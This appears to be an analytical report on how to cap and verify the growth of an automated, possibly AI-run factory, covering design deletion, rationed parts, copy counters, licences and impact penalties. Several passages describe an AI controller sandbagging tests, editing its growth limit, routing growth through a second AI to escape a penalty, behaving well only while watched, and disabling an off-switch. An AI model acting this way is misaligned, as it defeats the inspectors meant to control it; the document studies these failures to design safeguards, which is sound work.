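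Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge that this argument relies on. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps can't be, so people can't pass it on through documents alone.

In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the first atomic bomb would be too easy. But Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. This example shows how much skill the first bomb required, though it doesn't show how quickly such skill fades.

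Later weapons designers provide better evidence on that question. Gusterson (2005) describes American laboratories that could no longer test nuclear weapons and were training new scientists on simulations. Even replacing the epoxy in an old weapon could make a design team fear that the weapon would no longer work. These teams doubted their own changes even though they had decades of records and some experienced colleagues.

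The loss of skill can help disarmament last. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and argues that making disarmament harder to reverse means dismantling the whole system. On this view, scrapping the pump plant's workshop would be only a first step, and moving its engineers to other jobs for 20 years might matter more.

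The German navy acted as if it agreed that practice mattered. It kept engineers designing submarines, had yards build them and trained crews to sail them, although just locking its wartime drawings in a safe would have been cheaper and easier to hide. If it was right that drawings alone would not be enough, stopping the foreign projects would have lengthened its rebuild time more than confiscating the drawings.

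### When the skill is software

It is uncertain how far this argument applies to an automated factory. A machinist who can tell by sound that a cutter is about to break may be unable to explain how. An automated controller that detects the same problem uses software, which its owner can copy exactly even if no engineer can explain how it works. In MacKenzie and Spinardi's terms, the software is a computer file that anyone can store and transfer. Unlike the machinist's skill, it would not be lost when someone retires or get worse after 20 years without practice.

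This removes much of the protection that forgetting might otherwise provide. If the pump plant's owner closed the workshop but kept a working copy of its control software, the assembly skill would remain available. The owner wouldn't need to keep engineers employed abroad for years, as Germany did.

Some skill would still be hard to store. Software tuned to one set of machines may perform badly on new ones whose motors, bearings or steel are slightly different, and adjusting it takes trial runs. The contractors who make castings may rely on skilled workers. Software can also stop working if the computers or sensors it needs become unavailable. These problems would probably add weeks or months to a rebuild, but they seem much smaller than training a new generation of designers.

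Capable AI poses a different problem because it could shorten the design stage even without stored files. If a controller could redesign the pump machine in two weeks instead of five months, deleting the old design would delay it by only those two weeks plus the time to make and test new tooling. The remaining delays would be mostly physical, such as waiting six months for spindles.

### Limits on designs, programs and parts

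*Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, Large and colleagues, 1993), a RAND study of closed weapons production lines, suggests steps at shutdown that would make a later restart easier. A designer who wants rebuilding to take longer could use such a list to identify what a capacity cap may need to forbid.

The next table shows how several limits would affect the best-prepared pump plant, whose rebuild time is four months without them. Each figure assumes that the limit works as intended.

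| Limit | Rebuild time, months | How an owner might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of designs | 4 | Leave a design out |
| Ban on test builds, for a new type of machine | 8 | Test abroad, or test one part at a time |
| No spare spindles | 9 | Have a supplier store them |
| Delete designs and programs, or put them in escrow | 13 | Keep a copy |
| Delete designs and programs, and allow no spare spindles | 18 | Keep a copy and hide spindles |

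A design register would let inspectors know which machines the owner could build and which parts those machines need. If the register listed a faster pump machine that used a different spindle, inspectors could start watching purchases of that spindle too. The register wouldn't slow a rebuild, though, and competitors or thieves would want the designs in it.

Deletion saves the most time for outsiders but leaves the plant unable to expand in an emergency. Under escrow, an outside body holds the only copy and releases it in agreed circumstances, such as a flood that creates a sudden need for pumps. The owner would have to be able to run and repair the permitted machines without the escrowed files. ("Building limits on growth into machines and controllers" covers machines that hold no instructions of their own.)

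A ban on test builds is useful mainly before a new type of machine exists. It would not help against the present pump machines, which the plant has already tested by using them. For a new type, the owner could finish the drawings but would not know whether the tooling and assembly programs worked. Inspectors have some chance of finding a test build because it is a physical object. The ban would have to cover the owner's foreign partners as well, or the owner could have test builds done abroad, as Germany did in Finland and Spain. Good simulation would weaken the ban, although American weapons designers' nervousness about relying on it suggests that it doesn't fully replace testing for every product.

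The limit on spare spindles can't be zero, because machines need repairs. If the plant replaces two worn spindles a month and new ones take six months to arrive, it needs about 12 in stock. Those 12 could be used to build 12 extra machines, which could make 144 pumps a month, though the plant would then have none left for repairs. The model definition counts a set of parts as a machine once it includes a spindle, but an owner could argue that a crate of bare spindles isn't a set. A clearer rule would count every spindle above the repair stock as a machine, including any that a supplier is holding for the owner.

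### Why limits on information are hard to verify

The destruction of a design file is harder to verify than the destruction of a machine, because an inspector who watches someone delete a file knows only that one copy is gone. The owner might have another on a memory card or on a computer in another country. Copying a file takes no steel and hardly any electricity, so the checks on purchases and energy use that might expose a hidden workshop would not expose a hidden copy.

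Inspectors may not recognise a design even when they find it. NavWeaps reports that German naval engineers designed a range of submarines in the early 1930s under a cover name that referred to research on engine-trial vessels. An inspector with a list of project titles would have had little reason to examine that project. A modern owner could split the design of a pump machine into several files that each looked like part of a valve machine.

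An owner can give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each registered design, a short code that is calculated from the design file and changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors can later check whether a design is registered without having seen its contents beforehand. But they can't use fingerprints to find designs that the owner never registered.

Inspectors also cannot easily test whether a controller has lost a skill. They could ask it to build a pump machine without its old programs and time the work, but the controller could hide its skill by working slowly or making mistakes. If the controller is an AI system that learned from running the workshop, deleting the design files may not be enough, because the system might be able to reproduce them. Inspectors would then need some assurance about the AI system itself.

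When setting a capacity cap, it is safest to assume that the owner still has a copy of every design and program. Rebuilding at the pump plant would then take about nine months under a strict limit on spare spindles. If inspectors need three months to stop the work after seeing it, they should visit at least every six months, even if the owner has promised to delete the files.

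## Building limits on growth into machines and controllers

Inspectors visit the pump plant every six months, and nobody watches it in between. A designer can make those months safer by choosing machines that can't multiply without outside help, which limits what the controller can do. The designer can also give the controller an objective under which extra machines are worth little, so that it is less likely to try to add them.

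### A stop in the management software

A factory's management system can include an instruction to stop growth. In *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, the NASA engineer von Tiesenhausen (1982) outlines how a seed factory could grow into a field of identical factories on the Moon. A management system for the whole field tracks the number of factories and their output, and stops growth when the field reaches its planned capacity. The seed keeps the supervisory program, which includes the master plan for the field, and passes only subordinate programs to its copies.

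The equivalent at the pump plant would be a line of software that stops construction at 150 machines. This would prevent accidental growth, such as when groups of spare machines keep starting new copies after the plant has enough. But a controller that can edit the software can raise the limit to 1,500. Von Tiesenhausen was working out how to coordinate a factory that follows its instructions, and he did not specify where people could intervene.

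Removing the equipment for copying would be harder to reverse. Von Tiesenhausen suggests that each factory could dismantle this equipment after the growth phase and use the parts for production. If the factory needed to grow again, it could convert part of its production plant back, so removing the equipment would delay growth only by the time this conversion takes. If the pump plant needed two months to make its machines capable of building again, outsiders who needed three months to respond could stop it about a month after building resumed.

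The power supply in von Tiesenhausen's design might better restrain a factory that does not follow commands. Every factory draws electricity from a central system, so outsiders who ran that system could refuse to connect new factories. They would also have to limit the power going to each existing factory, because a factory powers its copy until the copy has its own working connection.

### Machines that need a signal

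Under broadcast control, a central computer stores the designs, works out each step and sends simple instructions to many machines at once. The machines themselves store no plans. Freitas and Merkle quote Merkle's 1992 description of such machines as "gutless wonders", barely able to interpret a command to move an arm by one nanometre. Similarly, the nucleus of a living cell sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins.

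If the hidden pump machine in the shed used broadcast control, it would be useless unless its owner could also get the signal to it. A thief who stole a machine would need the signal too. Freitas and Merkle call broadcast control inherently safe because the machines can't function alone, which is clearest when the central computer is large and under human control.

Freitas and Merkle's argument is sound for machines that escape from their owner, but not for threats from the owner or from a controller that runs the central computer. They also consider the machines' ability to switch rapidly to building something new an advantage, but under an output cap this ability would make a surge faster.

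Having outsiders run the transmitter would not by itself limit the number of machines, because a signal that reaches a hundred machines can reach a thousand. If they broadcast instructions for building one replacement, every idle machine with enough steel could follow them. They could prevent this by encrypting the instructions separately for each machine. If they issued 125 keys, a 126th machine would have none and could not read the instructions. The controller might respond by building machines with a different receiver, so the receiver should be a part that the plant can't make or replace.

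### Withheld parts and materials

A receiver that only outsiders can supply is a "vitamin", as are the parts that a seed can't make for itself. Biologists use the same principle to contain engineered bacteria. Freitas and Merkle describe a gut bacterium that lacks the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. It survives in the gut, where thymidine is available, but dies within 72 hours elsewhere.

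Alex Ellery, an engineer developing a self-copying lunar factory, proposes to control it through its supply of salt. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so the factory would need salt from Earth. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, explain that the factory would use the salt to make chemicals needed for extracting metals and for making glass, silicone and magnets. Without magnets, it could not make the motors it needs to build more machines. *Life without organic molecules* presents the need to import salt as the design's one drawback, but also as a way to shut down replication.

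Withholding salt is an imperfect way to stop the factory because the factory would recycle some of it. A factory cut off from Earth could probably keep working until losses had used up its stock. Expanding would be difficult, though, because each new factory would need its own salt.

Ellery and Eiben also propose a second switch on the Moon itself. A central site near the south pole would mine asteroid material for tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, and could withhold them. They acknowledge that central supply hubs would become bottlenecks as the number of factories grew. They also say that rationing salt would not work on Mars, presumably because salt is easier to find there, so a vitamin has to be chosen for the location as well as the machine.

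### Rationing spindles at the pump plant

Suppose the pump plant can't make its own spindles, and its hundred spare machines are building more machines. If they have all the spindles they can use, the number of these machines grows by 20 percent a month. If outsiders release only five spindles a month beyond those needed for repairs, growth becomes linear instead of exponential, as with the purchased motors in the earlier example.

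The table compares these cases with a controller that has already stored 200 spindles and one that learns to make its own after a year. It leaves out the hundred machines that keep making pumps.

| Months | Unlimited spindles | Five a month | Five a month and 200 in store | Five a month, then its own after month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 299 | 130 | 299 | 130 |
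| 12 | 892 | 160 | 360 | 160 |
| 18 | 2,662 | 190 | 390 | 478 |
| 24 | 7,950 | 220 | 420 | 1,427 |

The stockpile of spindles allows about six months of rapid growth and leaves the plant 200 machines ahead, but growth then returns to five machines a month. A substitute for the spindles weakens the limit more, because exponential growth resumes from whatever number of machines the plant has reached. An inspector should limit the stock of spindles, but worry more about research into replacing them.

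Other parts of Ellery and Eiben's plan might slow that research. They would freeze each machine's neural network before use so that it couldn't learn. Each machine could receive messages but not send any, so the machines couldn't pool their computing power. These restrictions would do little at a plant where a central controller designs the new parts.

An exchange rule would be stricter than a monthly ration. The supplier would hand over a new spindle only when the plant returned a worn one, so the plant's total number of spindles could not rise. The plant might try to return fakes, but the supplier could check serial numbers.

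Withholding spindles does not stop machines that already have them. If outsiders cut off the supply on the first day of a surge and two spindles wore out each month, a plant with 150 machines would still have 144 running three months later. Withholding a vitamin that machines use up would stop production much sooner. Suppose each pump needs a seal that only outsiders make. If they deliver 1,000 seals a month and never let the plant store more than 500, a surge can produce at most 500 extra pumps, even from 990 machines. This protection would disappear at once if the plant found a substitute seal, so it makes sense to ration spindles too.

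### Counters, expiry dates and records

The Foresight guidelines recommend that designers limit the proliferation of self-copying systems. A direct way is to limit how many copies each machine can make, but growth depends heavily on the limit chosen. Freitas and Merkle give a formula for machines that make all their copies in one round and then stop. The next table applies the formula to growth from a single machine.

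| Rounds of copying | One copy each, then stop | Two copies each, then stop | Two copies every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 63 | 243 |
| 10 | 11 | 2,047 | 59,049 |

If each machine can copy itself only once, only the newest machine can build another, so growth is linear. A limit of two copies per machine still allows exponential growth. The strictest limit is zero copies, so a central factory has to make every machine. Ellery and Eiben consider this impractical because it gives up most of the appeal of self-replication. For someone designing a capacity cap, slower growth would be an advantage, as long as the controller did not also run the central factory.

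*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that get shorter when a cell divides. Each machine would have a tail of blank memory cells and would physically remove one in each round of copying. Its offspring would start with the shortened tail, and copying would end when no memory cells were left. With two offspring per round, a tail of 13 cells would limit the population to about 1.6 million.

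Ellery expects removing a physical part to be more robust than changing a number in software. But the design needs a second counter to stop each machine at two offspring per round, and a fault in that counter could lead to runaway growth. He compares this to cancer, in which cells escape the normal limit on division. If each of 1.6 million machines had a one-in-a-million chance of such a fault, the chance of at least one fault would be about 80 percent.

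Copying errors could also alter the instructions that set the limit. Ellery and Eiben would use error-correcting codes, which add redundant data so a machine can detect and repair errors. The Foresight guidelines recommend encrypting the blueprint so any copying error scrambles it. Both methods protect against accidental changes, but neither would stop a controller that deliberately wrote new instructions.

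The guidelines also recommend programming devices with termination dates, but a distant date hardly slows growth. If every machine in the pump plant's growing group stopped after 12 months, the group would still grow by about 17 percent a month instead of 20. A new machine takes five machine-months to build, so expiry alone would prevent growth only if machines lasted five months or less.

Expiry dates would be more useful as licences that outsiders had to renew yearly for each machine. A hidden machine would then stop within a year, and outsiders could count the renewals to learn how many machines were in use. The controller could try to reset the clocks or build machines without them, so the part that checks the licence should be another vitamin.

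The guidelines also recommend audit trails, which would record each act of copying. If the record listed every machine's parent, date and spindle number, an inspector who found an unlisted machine might be able to work out where it came from. Sending each entry immediately to an outside computer would prevent the controller from altering it later, but the controller could still leave a machine out unless new machines needed a key that outsiders issued only on registration.

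The guidelines did not become American law. According to Freitas and Merkle, a nanotechnology bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2003 called for a study of possible standards for self-replicating machines. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

### Bounded targets and charges for machines

If the controller is an AI system, a designer may be able to choose an objective for it that gains nothing from surplus machines. A firm or state that controls the machines already has its own objectives, so the designer would have to rely on penalties and physical limits.

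A bounded target gives the controller full credit for delivering 1,000 pumps a month and no extra credit for delivering more. The controller would then gain nothing if the cap on output lapsed, which removes one of its strongest reasons to build more machines. It would still have reason to build spare machines in case of breakdowns, and possibly others to check its count. Accepting any number from 980 to 1,000 would weaken the incentive to check endlessly. But if using materials didn't reduce its credit, the controller would have no reason to avoid building machines it didn't need.

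A penalty for holding machines supplies that reason. Suppose a controller is scored on the pumps it delivers and loses the equivalent of 2 pumps a month for every machine above 100. Building a surplus machine and holding it for a year then lowers the score by 30 pumps, 24 for the penalty and 6 for materials. If a lapse at the end of that year would let the machine make 120 extra pumps, building it is worthwhile only if the chance of a lapse is above 25 percent. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 5 percent.

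The charge also discourages useful spares. In the earlier breakdown example, a controller penalized only for the pumps it failed to make would have 117 machines, enough to meet its target in about 19 months out of 20. With the charge, it would stop at 113 and meet the target in only about three months out of four. A designer can allow for this by starting the charge at 120 machines instead of 100.

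The charge has to cover everything in the model definition of capacity, or the controller could keep kits of parts for free.

### A penalty on the ability to produce

Any list of penalised equipment may leave something out, so a designer could instead penalise changes in what the controller can do, whatever causes them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed such a penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*.

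The designer first chooses some auxiliary goals, which the agent is not trying to achieve. For each possible action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve those goals afterwards, and how well it could achieve them if it did nothing at that step. The difference determines the penalty:

score = task reward − λ × (sum of |*Q*<sub>i</sub>(action) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(nothing)|) ÷ (sum of *Q*<sub>i</sub>(nothing))

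*Q*<sub>i</sub> is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it pursued that goal as well as possible from then on. The designer sets λ, the strength of the penalty. The vertical bars mean that losses of ability count as well as gains.

At the pump plant, the auxiliary goal could be to make as many pumps as possible in the next three months. Building new machines would not help with that goal, because three months is too short for them to make up for the resources used to build them. A plant with 150 machines could make 4,500 pumps in three months. If the controller finishes a surplus machine, the plant could make 30 more, so the penalty is λ × 30 ÷ 4,500, or λ ÷ 150.

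Suppose the controller assigns a 10 percent chance to the cap lapsing with 12 months of production left. The surplus machine is then worth 12 pumps on average and uses materials worth 6 pumps, for a gain of 6 pumps. The penalty exceeds this gain if λ is above 900.

Repairing a broken machine raises the plant's ability by about as much as finishing a new one, so with λ at 1,500, either would bring a penalty of 10 pumps. The controller would not build the surplus machine, but it would still repair one it needed to meet its target, since that machine makes 10 pumps every month. If a lapse were almost certain, a surplus machine would be worth nearly as much as a needed one, and no value of λ would work well for discouraging the surplus machine without also discouraging the repair.

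The original formula would also penalise the controller for scrapping surplus machines, because that reduces its ability. A designer who wanted only to limit growth could penalise only increases in ability.

Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in five small grid worlds, with randomly generated auxiliary goals. In one, the agent would be switched off before finishing its task unless it disabled the switch. An ordinary agent disabled it, while the agent with the penalty left it alone, because disabling it would have greatly increased what the agent could do later. In another, the agent with the penalty took a longer route to avoid pushing a box into a corner where it could never move the box again.

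Those worlds were small enough for the agent to calculate its abilities directly. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, also from 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used SafeLife, a larger simulated world where a neural network had to estimate those abilities. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects. The two papers are good evidence that the penalty can change an agent's behaviour, but weak evidence about how it would affect a capable controller that has months to plan and a reason to look for ways round it.

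Part of the difficulty is choosing a baseline against which to compare each action. The formula compares an action with doing nothing now, so it penalizes the controller once for finishing a machine and not at all for keeping it. If the baseline were the plant's original state, the penalty would continue for as long as the machine existed. But the formula would also penalize the controller for changes that other people made, which could give it a reason to interfere with them. A third baseline is a world in which the controller had never acted. In that world, the original pump machines would have worn out after nine years without maintenance, so even the hundred machines the plant needs would count as an increase.

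Delayed effects can escape the penalty entirely. Suppose the controller orders a machine that a supplier will deliver and install in six months. The order brings no penalty because it does not change what the plant could make in the next three months. The machine's arrival brings none either, because the machine would have arrived even if the controller had done nothing that day. If an auxiliary goal covered the next year, the order would bring a penalty, but the controller would have to predict much further ahead.

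If the penalty covers only what the controller itself could make, the controller could also avoid it by having a contractor or a second AI system own the new machines. The controller could design the second system to refuse its requests, which would keep the controller's own ability low while total capacity grew. A broader penalty could include machines held by anyone the controller can influence, but estimating that influence is much harder than counting machines.

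### Safeguards against an unwilling controller

All the limits on objectives depend on the controller having the intended objective and estimating its abilities honestly. Training may fail to produce that objective, as it did with the agent that learned to hoard keys. Inspectors can test a controller, but one that behaves well in a test may behave differently once the cap has lapsed.

Safeguards on machines can work without the controller's cooperation if outsiders hold something that the controller can't replace.

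| Safeguard | What outsiders need to hold | How an unwilling controller could defeat it | Works without cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth limit in the software | Control of the software | Change the number | No, if the controller can edit it |
| Copy counters | Supply of the counters | Build machines without them | Only if machines can't run without the supplied counter |
| Audit trail | A copy of the records | Leave machines out | No |
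| Expiry dates | Renewal keys | Reset or remove the clocks | Only if the plant can't replace the licence part |
| Coded instructions | Transmitter and keys | Write its own instructions and change the receivers | Only if the plant can't replace the receivers |
| Rationed spindles | Supply, with a limit on stocks | Find a substitute or another supplier | Yes, until it does |
| Rationed seals | Supply, with a limit on stocks | Find a substitute or another supplier | Yes, until it does |

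Rationing is the strongest of these limits because outsiders can apply it without access to the controller's software. It is also the easiest to test, since an inspector can ask independent engineers to try to build a machine without the rationed part. If they succeed within a month, the part is a poor choice for rationing.

A good objective is still worth having alongside a ration because it makes a surge less likely, while the ration limits the size of the surge if the objective fails. Suppose the objective has a 5 percent chance of failing, and the failure goes unnoticed for a year. With unlimited spindles, the plant could have about 990 machines by then and make 26,700 extra pumps in a three-month surge. With five spindles a month, it would have 260 machines and could make 4,800 extra pumps in the same three months.

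Ellery and Eiben warn that partial control over a machine's learning and evolution is more dangerous than none, because it creates an illusion of control. The warning is fair for a designer who would allow more machines or fewer inspections because a controller seems to have the right objective, but it is too strong for a spindle ration, which reduces the size of a surge even if a few spindles get around it.
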